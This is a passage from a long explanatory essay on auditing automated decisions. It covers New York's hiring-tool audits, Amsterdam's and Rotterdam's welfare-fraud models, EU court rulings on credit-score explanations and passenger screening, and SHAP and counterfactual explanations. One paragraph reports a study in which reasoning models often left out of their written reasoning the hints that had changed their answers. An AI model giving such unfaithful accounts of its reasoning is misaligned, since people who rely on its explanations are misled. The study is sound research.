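With ten unknown applicants in the example above, the second group's rate could be anywhere from 8/30 to 18/30, and its impact ratio from 0.53 to 1.2, before allowing for chance. By this method, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

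The rules also let auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company's audit may include very little of its own hiring data. Readers often could not tell how much. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data instead. About 16% of the reports did so, and in some of these the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores produce similar rates for every group, whatever the tool does.

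### Why a guarantee for each group costs more

Regulators might prefer a guarantee for every group to a set of uncertain ratios. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculates the cost for failure rates, in a paper that treats conformance as a rate under declared conditions. Let a group make up a share m of all cases and fail at rate g, while everyone else fails at rate r. The overall failure rate is

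(1 − m) × r + m × g

If the limit is 5%, and the system fails 15% of the time for the group and 2% of the time for everyone else, the overall rate stays below the limit as long as the group's share of the people concerned, m, is less than (5 − 2)/(15 − 2), or about 23%. The system can therefore comply even if its failure rate for nearly a quarter of those people is three times the limit.

If the group makes up 1% of cases, the overall failure rate is only 2.13%. deVadoss considers an audit of 400 random cases that allows at most 11 failures. Passing it establishes a failure rate below 5% with 97.5% confidence, and the system has an 85% chance of passing. About four of the 400 cases come from the small group, and even if none of them failed, that would only support the claim that the group's failure rate is below about 60%.

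To test the group properly, the auditor needs 312 cases from it, enough to give a group with a true failure rate of 2% an 80% chance of passing. Because one case in a hundred comes from the group, the auditor has to draw about 31,200 cases to get 312.

| Group's share of cases | Overall failure rate | Chance that an audit of 400 passes the system | Total cases needed to test the group |
|---|---|---|---|
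| 1% | 2.13% | 85% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 2.65% | 63% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.30% | 33% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.60% | 4% | 1,560 |

The failure rates are invented, but the factor of 1/m applies to any random sample, as it did to chatbot questions about private individuals. An auditor who can pick cases by group needs only the 312 cases. Testing many groups raises that number somewhat, because each extra test gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

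Auditors of hiring tools can seldom pick cases in this way, because they work from the applications that employers received. Suppose a tool selects applicants from a small group and a very large one at exactly the same observed rate. For the 95% interval around their impact ratio to exclude 0.8, the small group needs about 77 applicants if the tool selects half of them, and about 700 if it selects a tenth. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, the second case requires about 70,000 applications in total. Pooling several employers' records can provide enough applications, but the result then does not describe any particular employer.

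The city's rules let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is meant to keep out unreliable ratios, but a ratio's reliability depends mainly on the number of people in the group, not their share of the data. An auditor may omit a group of 1,900 in a pool of 100,000 applicants, even though its ratio would be fairly precise, but must include a group of 20 in a pool of 120. In practice, the omitted groups are mostly Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders.

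### How many employers published an audit

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students searched each company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

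The roughly 95% of employers without a report were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that their software falls outside the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two companies can use identical software and have different duties if one gives the score more weight than any other criterion and the other says it doesn't. Outsiders can't check how much weight a company gives the score. The researchers can therefore count employers that comply but not employers that fail to, a result they call "null compliance."

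Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8. They can't prove that companies hide bad results, but companies have a clear incentive to do so, because a discrimination suit that relies on the published ratio could cost much more than the maximum fines for one violation, which total $547,500 a year.

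Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger collection of audits and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier count than it seems to. The 386 ratios in that count came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 in each. If 2.3% of ratios are low, a report with 30 ratios has a roughly even chance of including at least one low ratio.

### What the city did about it

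The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints and had received two, according to Hoodline (2026). When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, 75% of their calls never reached the department, which is a likely reason it had received so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

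The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review did not cover employers that had published none, where the most serious violations would be.

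The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to route complaints properly and to consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations already identified. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a department that waits for complaints and reviews only published audits would have no such evidence whether or not non-compliance was widespread. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits and benefits from stricter enforcement, though their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

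Enforcement has probably become a greater risk for employers since then. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department enforcing the law had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new data analysis division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, and a bill before the council would create an office with an online portal for complaints about AI. Local Law 144 only requires employers to disclose figures, whereas Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

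### Is a narrow duty at least checkable?

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it asks for something auditors can deliver. Nobody can certify that a hiring tool is free of bias, but an auditor can calculate an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The Comptroller's 17 findings support this defence because they show that outsiders could identify problems the department had missed. The errors that Gerchick and colleagues found from the published tables alone also support it. In some tables, a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Auditors had often disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, so even this formula left room for interpretation.

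But outsiders can check the arithmetic only after an employer publishes it, and whether the employer has to publish depends on how much weight its recruiters give to a score. This test of scope is the law's weakest point, and no statistical method can fix it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A reader can therefore confirm that the calculations are correct without learning whether the numbers describe the tool in use.

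Parts of this problem are easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found that some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They propose that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and that the city keep all audits in one public place. Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any software that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. With both changes, the city could treat a missing audit as a violation as soon as it knew that an employer used such software.

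The law may also affect hiring in ways that audits don't show. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it has stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, though it still uses them elsewhere. The law doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, so nobody can tell whether its New York applicants are better off.

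## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: a fairness requirement met in testing and missed in use

New York's law makes employers publish how often a tool selects people from different groups, but not how often it is wrong about them. Amsterdam set a harder test for Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, by comparing how often it wrongly flagged people in different groups. After a correction, the model passed this test on past applications but later failed it on live ones. In 2025 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project.

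### What the city wanted

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Recipients must repay any overpayment, and the city expected the model to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and to save €2.4 million.

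Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a score above 0.56 flagged the application for further investigation. The model could not refuse anyone benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

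The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Its criticism led the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the committee still asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

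### Four ways to count the same errors

A false positive here is an application that the model flags although it doesn't warrant investigation. The city chose to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by all applicants in that group. It reasoned that this would spread needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated the false positive share and three other measures for the original model.

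| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

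Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth because the groups' *base rates* differ. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who warranted investigation according to the city's data. The table's figures imply a base rate of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others.

The city's measure equals the false positive rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so at the same false positive rate, a group with a higher base rate gets a lower figure. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%, it would have met its requirement exactly, but a non-Dutch applicant whose papers were in order would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. The measure's practical advantage is that the city can calculate it by investigating only the people the model flags. The false positive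 rate also requires knowing how many of the others had nothing wrong with their applications.

No choice of measure avoids the conflict, as a small hypothetical example shows. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 200 faulty applications in group A and 400 in group B. A model finds half of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 100 people correctly and 80 wrongly in group A, and 200 correctly and 60 wrongly in group B. People with sound applications are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, but 44% of flags are wrong in group A and 23% in group B. To lower group A's share of wrong flags to 23% while still finding 100 faulty applications, the model could wrongly flag only 30 people there. People with sound applications would then have a 3.75% chance of being flagged in group A, compared with 10% in group B.

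In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of faulty applications that the model finds and f the false positive rate, then

wrong flags / right flags = f × (1 − b) / (d × b)

If f and d are the same for two groups but b is not, the ratio of wrong to right flags has to differ. The formula therefore rules out a useful model that wrongly flags some people and still equalises f, d and the reliability of a flag across groups with different base rates. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing one kind of bias always increases another, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once. The city could also equalise both error measures in the example by finding only 75 of the 400 faulty applications in group B, but that would treat the groups unequally in a different way.

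### Reweighting the training data

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors and found the opposite bias, towards wrongly investigating women and Dutch nationals.

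To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, if investigators had found problems in 600 of 1,000 non-Western cases and 400 of 1,000 Western ones, counting each of the 600 as five-sixths of a case and each of the 400 as one and a quarter would give both groups a weighted total of 500. Swapping the two groups' weights for the cases without problems would give 500 in each group there too. Nationality and outcome would then be unrelated in the weighted data, so inputs that correlate with nationality would be less useful for predicting the outcome.

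After the city applied weights of this kind, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and others. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Smart Check was still ready for use under the city's fairness requirement, which covered only the groups the city had thought to name.

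### The pilot

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports and between April and July according to the Algorithm Register. The model was again biased, but now it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It also sent more people to investigators than before, although it was meant to send fewer. The improvement seen in testing disappeared, as a flagged application was about as likely to deserve investigation as one picked by a caseworker.

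Some of the new bias may have been due to chance, as with the small groups in New York's audits, because a 22% gap between women and men could amount to fewer than 20 people. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would leave only earlier applications to compare with, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

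In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about twelve more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

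### Why the tests did not predict the pilot

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. The labels it learned to predict recorded whether city staff had considered a case worth investigating, not whether the person had committed fraud. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups had made serious errors, but staff also wrongly labelled another 50 people in the second group as worth investigating. A model that reproduced the labels perfectly would have no false positives when tested against them, yet it would wrongly flag those 50 people. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, stresses that nobody can detect this from the dataset alone, because that requires knowing what the labels mean.

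The second difficulty was that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. If a model finds 60% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, then among 1,000 applications of which half are faulty, it flags 300 rightly and 100 wrongly, so three in four flags are correct. If only 70 of the 1,000 are faulty, the same model flags 42 rightly and 186 wrongly, so fewer than one in five flags is correct. Lighthouse Reports suspects that this difference made the threshold of 0.56 too low for live applications. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrongful flags.

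A higher threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in live use may have differed from those in the test data. Suppose the model wrongly flags 25% of applicants with complicated finances and 5% of the rest. If 40% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the test data have complicated finances, the model wrongly flags 13% of each group and passes the fairness test. If the shares in live use are 60% for Dutch applicants and 30% for non-Dutch applicants, the same model wrongly flags 17% of the Dutch and 11% of the non-Dutch. The reweighting could have had a similar effect. The data scientists chose weights to offset a link between nationality and outcome among people already investigated, and if that link was weaker among new applicants, the correction was too strong. Nobody has established which happened, and Lighthouse Reports calls the model's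 decline difficult to attribute.

Better test data would have required many more investigations. To learn how many faulty applications a model misses, investigators have to examine people it did not flag, ideally a random sample. Data professionals told Weerts that such samples are hard to justify within their organisations, because inspectors see little point in checking people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong, and that studying rare violations requires very large samples. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, finding 100 of them takes about 3,300 random investigations, twice the number of applications in the pilot. Nearly all of those investigations would be of innocent people, which is the harm that Smart Check was supposed to reduce.

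### What journalists found in Rotterdam's files

Since 2017, Rotterdam had used a much larger model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The model combined 500 decision trees, each a sequence of yes/no questions, and used 315 inputs. Each year the city investigated, on average, the 1,000 or so people with the highest scores. It suspended the model in 2021.

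Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how reporters obtained the code and the model after a year of requests and negotiation. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the source code of some charts. The reporters made two copies of the data, one listing everybody as a man and the other listing everybody as a woman, and ran the model on both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group, although every other recorded fact was identical. In a similar experiment, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as fluent speakers to be flagged.

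The files also revealed faults that no table of results by group would have shown. The training data contained 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative set, yet age was the most influential input, and being young raised a person's score. About half of the training cases were labelled as fraud, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that caseworkers could write comments about a person's attitude, but the model's input recorded only whether there was a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

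Rotterdam withheld the labels, so the reporters could show who received high scores but not how often those scores were wrong. In Amsterdam, data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. This gave the reporters error rates for Smart Check, but they had to trust the totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A complete audit would need the model, the individual records and reliable outcomes.

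### Did the process work?

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after one pilot, while Rotterdam used its model for about four years. By that comparison, Amsterdam's process worked. The city said in advance which errors it would count, tested the model again in live use, and accepted the result. The pilot mattered most, because the consultations with experts and the bias test on older applications had all favoured going ahead. After its last edit in September 2025, the public register entry listed the model as out of use but still included the claims that it treats groups more equally than staff do and selects cases better.

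Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, draws the opposite lesson, that Amsterdam used every recommended tool on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He argues partly on statistical grounds that equal treatment of migrants overall does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular district. He is right that groups can be subdivided like this indefinitely. Eight yes/no characteristics define 256 subgroups, and 1,600 applications would provide an average of about six people for each. No pilot of a realistic size could show that a model is fair to all of them, so de Koning's "definitely" was never achievable. A city can verify a narrower requirement, such as a maximum gap in false positive share between a few named groups, if it collects enough live cases. One failed pilot doesn't show that every model would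 miss such a target.

Dutch equal treatment law does not require equal rates. As Weerts explains, an apparently neutral method that particularly disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is effective, necessary and proportionate. The American four-fifths rule does not apply, and judges weigh each case in its context. Amsterdam therefore chose its numerical requirement itself, and meeting it would not have settled whether Smart Check was legal. But the pilot would have counted heavily against the model, since more investigations with no better success rate are hard to defend as necessary. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts thinks such systems could be acceptable in some cases but doubts they are worth the cost of building and running them properly.

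De Zwart also objected that a government shouldn't judge citizens by patterns in other people's past behaviour. That objection doesn't depend on error rates, so no test result could answer it. It applies less obviously to caseworkers, who look at the application in front of them. But Amsterdam has gone back to relying on caseworkers, and its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

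## Credit scores and passenger screening: two rulings of the EU's highest court

City staff could read Amsterdam's Smart Check model and see which facts had raised an applicant's score. Credit agencies usually keep their formulas secret, so people with a bad score have to rely on data protection law to learn the reasons. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that they have a right to an explanation. In a 2022 case about airline passengers, the court had gone further and ruled out self-learning systems for screening them, partly because the results might be impossible to explain.

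### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

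In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, refused to act because it thought the agency had told CK enough. CK challenged the refusal in another court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert said this included the data about her that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value that each fact received, and the ranges within which different facts receive the same value. It also included a year's worth of scores produced by the same rule, so that CK could check whether the agency's account was true.

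The CJEU ruled that the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and can contest the result. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this duty, because she could not be expected to follow either. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the agency from this duty. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The agency must also explain any difference between the score it sent CK and the one that counted against her.

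A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. An authority that holds the real formula can also compare it with the company's explanation, which CK could not do herself.

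### What national courts made of it

The right to an explanation applies only if a score counts as an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the CJEU's 2023 ruling on the German agency SCHUFA, a score counts as one if another company "draws strongly" on it when accepting or rejecting a customer. The right therefore applies even if the other company makes the final choice. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes an agency that denied making automated decisions, but the Austrian court disagreed and ordered it to explain its procedure.

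Less than two weeks after the ruling in CK's case, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment. In Germany, a Bavarian court held in 2025 that an agency must explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy was no defence. The court also accepted that people may claim damages when an opaque process leaves them feeling powerless.

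In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that the macroeconomic statistics a credit agency feeds into its formula are not in themselves personal data, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026). A lower court had ordered an agency to hand them over as part of a person's right of access. Agencies must still explain a score, but they may be able to do so without revealing every number behind it. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, had already questioned whether the CJEU's ruling makes scoring more transparent.

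The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with serious effects in areas the Act classifies as high-risk, which include credit scoring. It applies only where no other EU law already grants it, so AlgoSoc asks what it adds to the GDPR.

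Article 86 probably adds most where an employee makes the decision with the help of a score, because the GDPR's right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. But the duty to explain falls on the company that uses the system, such as the phone operator in a case like CK's. That company may know nothing about how the agency calculates its scores. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. An amendment has since postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, so it is unclear how far people can already use this right.

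### Two explanations of the same score

A small invented model shows what an agency could tell someone like CK. Every applicant starts with 90 points. The model subtracts 40 points if the applicant has moved recently, missed a bill or both, and 8 points for a low income. The phone company accepts anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant who has moved recently, has missed a bill and has a low income scores 42, so the company refuses her.

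*Feature attribution* divides a score among the facts that went into it. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP starts from the average score of a reference group, adds the applicant's facts one at a time, and measures how much the expected score changes with each. The size of each change depends on the order in which the facts are added, so SHAP averages the changes over all possible orders.

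Suppose half of all applicants have moved recently, half have missed a bill, half have a low income, and these facts are unrelated. Three quarters of applicants then lose the 40 points and half lose the 8, so the average score is 90 − 30 − 4 = 56. SHAP divides the 14-point gap between this average and the applicant's score of 42 among the three facts. If it adds the recent move first, the expected deduction rises from 30 points to 40, which lowers her expected score by 10. Adding the missed bill then changes nothing, because she has already lost the 40 points. In the reverse order, the missed bill lowers the score by 10 and the move changes nothing. Averaged over both orders, each contributes −5. Low income contributes −4, and the three numbers add up to −14.

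A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the facts, ideally the smallest, that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In the example, changing any single fact leaves the applicant with at most 50 points. If she had neither moved nor missed a bill, she would have had 82. The explanation is therefore "You would have been accepted if you had not moved recently and had not missed a bill."

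| Fact | SHAP, compared with all applicants | SHAP, compared with an applicant who has none of the three | Change in score if only this fact were different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved recently | −5 | −20 | 0 |
| Missed a bill | −5 | −20 | 0 |
| Low income | −4 | −8 | +8 |

All the numbers in the table are correct, but they measure different things. SHAP ranks low income last, yet income is the only fact that would have raised the score if it alone had been different. An applicant who read the attributions as advice might wait until her move was no longer recent and find that her score was still 42. Dun & Bradstreet's phrase "equal weighting" would fairly describe the move and the missed bill here, but it would not help the applicant either.

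The CJEU's suggestion about different personal data is almost exactly a counterfactual. This was a good choice because a counterfactual is a precise statement about the model, and an authority can check it by running the model once with the changed facts. A company can also provide a counterfactual without publishing its formula, although someone who collected enough counterfactuals could reconstruct much of the formula.

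Counterfactuals have weaknesses too. A decision based on twenty inputs usually has many possible counterfactuals, and the company chooses which to reveal. It could tell an applicant that €300 more income would have been enough and leave out that a different nationality would also have been enough. The advice may also become outdated, since the company can replace the model before she earns the extra €300.

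### Do the explanations hold up?

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods, including SHAP, on data about credit, criminal justice, news texts and images. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, and even whether an input had raised or lowered the result. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements in their daily work. Most had no principled way to resolve them and relied on whichever method they personally preferred.

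When explanation methods disagree, a company can choose among them after seeing the results. If one method gives a large role to a fact that looks discriminatory and another gives it a small role, the company can send the applicant the second explanation and still accurately report what that method calculated. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, as the table above shows.

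A more serious problem is that attributions may not predict how a model responds to a change. Suppose a model uses only income, its average score is 55, and an applicant scores 45. SHAP has to assign the whole difference to income, so the attribution is −10. Earning another €100 would raise the applicant's score by 5 in one such model and lower it by 5 in another. The attribution is the same in both, so nobody can tell from it which model the company has.

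Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) generalised this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between a score and a reference value, and whose attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. They proved that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, using such attributions to infer how a model responds to a change in its input can be no better than random guessing.

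The theorem describes what can happen when nothing else is known about the model. If an auditor knows that a scorecard just adds up points, a negative attribution for a missed bill does show that the missed bill lowered the score. Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest a simple remedy of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For a refused applicant, this means searching for counterfactuals.

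Later work has fixed some of these faults. Earlier research found that even exactly calculated SHAP values can mislead people about which inputs have more influence. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) redefines the quantity that SHAP distributes among the inputs, and this avoids all the known examples of the problem. A company using the new version can still choose from several defensible sets of numbers.

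Language models can write their own explanations, which are much easier to read than a list of attributions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how truthful these explanations are. They added hints about the answer to exam questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The rates may differ for newer models, but a lender that uses a language model's explanations still needs to test them, for instance by changing the fact that the model cites and checking whether the decision changes.

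The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A list of attributions would often not be enough for this. A counterfactual is more useful because it shows applicants which facts to check for errors. In the example, if the missed bill belonged to somebody else with the same name, the applicant would know to object to it.

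### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be as complicated as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. She wants lenders and courts to use models that are simple enough to read instead of explaining complex ones.

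Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often negligible for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and payment history. In her best-known example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use.

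The phone company's model supports her view. One sentence describes it completely: "Start at 90, subtract 40 for a recent move or a missed bill, and subtract 8 for a low income." An applicant learns more from this sentence than from any column in the table, and she can work out every counterfactual herself. The CJEU found complex formulas insufficient, but this one is simple.

Readable models have limits, though. They work poorly on raw images, sound and text, where single pixels or words mean little on their own. A person could read any one of the 500 decision trees in Rotterdam's welfare model but could not work out what they did together. Finding a small model that is also accurate can take a lot of computation and expertise. An agency that makes money from a secret formula has little reason to look for one.

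A readable model can also be wrong, as Smart Check's pilot showed. Staff could not learn from reading the model that the labels it was trained on were unreliable. Even a perfectly clear rule might have misjudged CK. But a readable model does remove doubt about whether the explanation matches the calculation, which is a large part of what CK spent years in court over.

### Screening airline passengers

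The judges had dealt with a case where a mistaken result can bring a person to the attention of the police. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines pass their booking data, called passenger name records (PNR), to a special unit in each country. The unit's software checks every passenger against police databases and against criteria that are supposed to indicate terrorism or serious crime. The European Commission's (2020) examples of such criteria include luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay, and a route that is both longer and more expensive than a normal traveller would choose. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect.

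The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which the judges said rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They added that because such systems are opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had selected a passenger. Human review of the match would then be pointless, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy in court, particularly the chance to show that the result was discriminatory.

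The two reasons exclude slightly different systems. A neural network that engineers train once and then leave unchanged does not revise its own criteria, so on a literal reading it might be allowed. But it can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning, and the judges' argument about review and remedies applies to it in full. A government using such a network would have to show that its staff can tell why the network flagged a particular passenger. Research on attribution methods suggests this would be difficult. Analysts could, however, use machine learning to find a pattern in old cases and then write it down as a fixed criterion, which reviewers could read and apply.

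A member of staff must use objective criteria to review every match before the unit passes it on, and must keep records of the review. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion. Passengers don't necessarily get to see the screening criteria while the authorities are handling their case, but they must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. If a passenger sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria themselves, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

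### Why most matches are wrong

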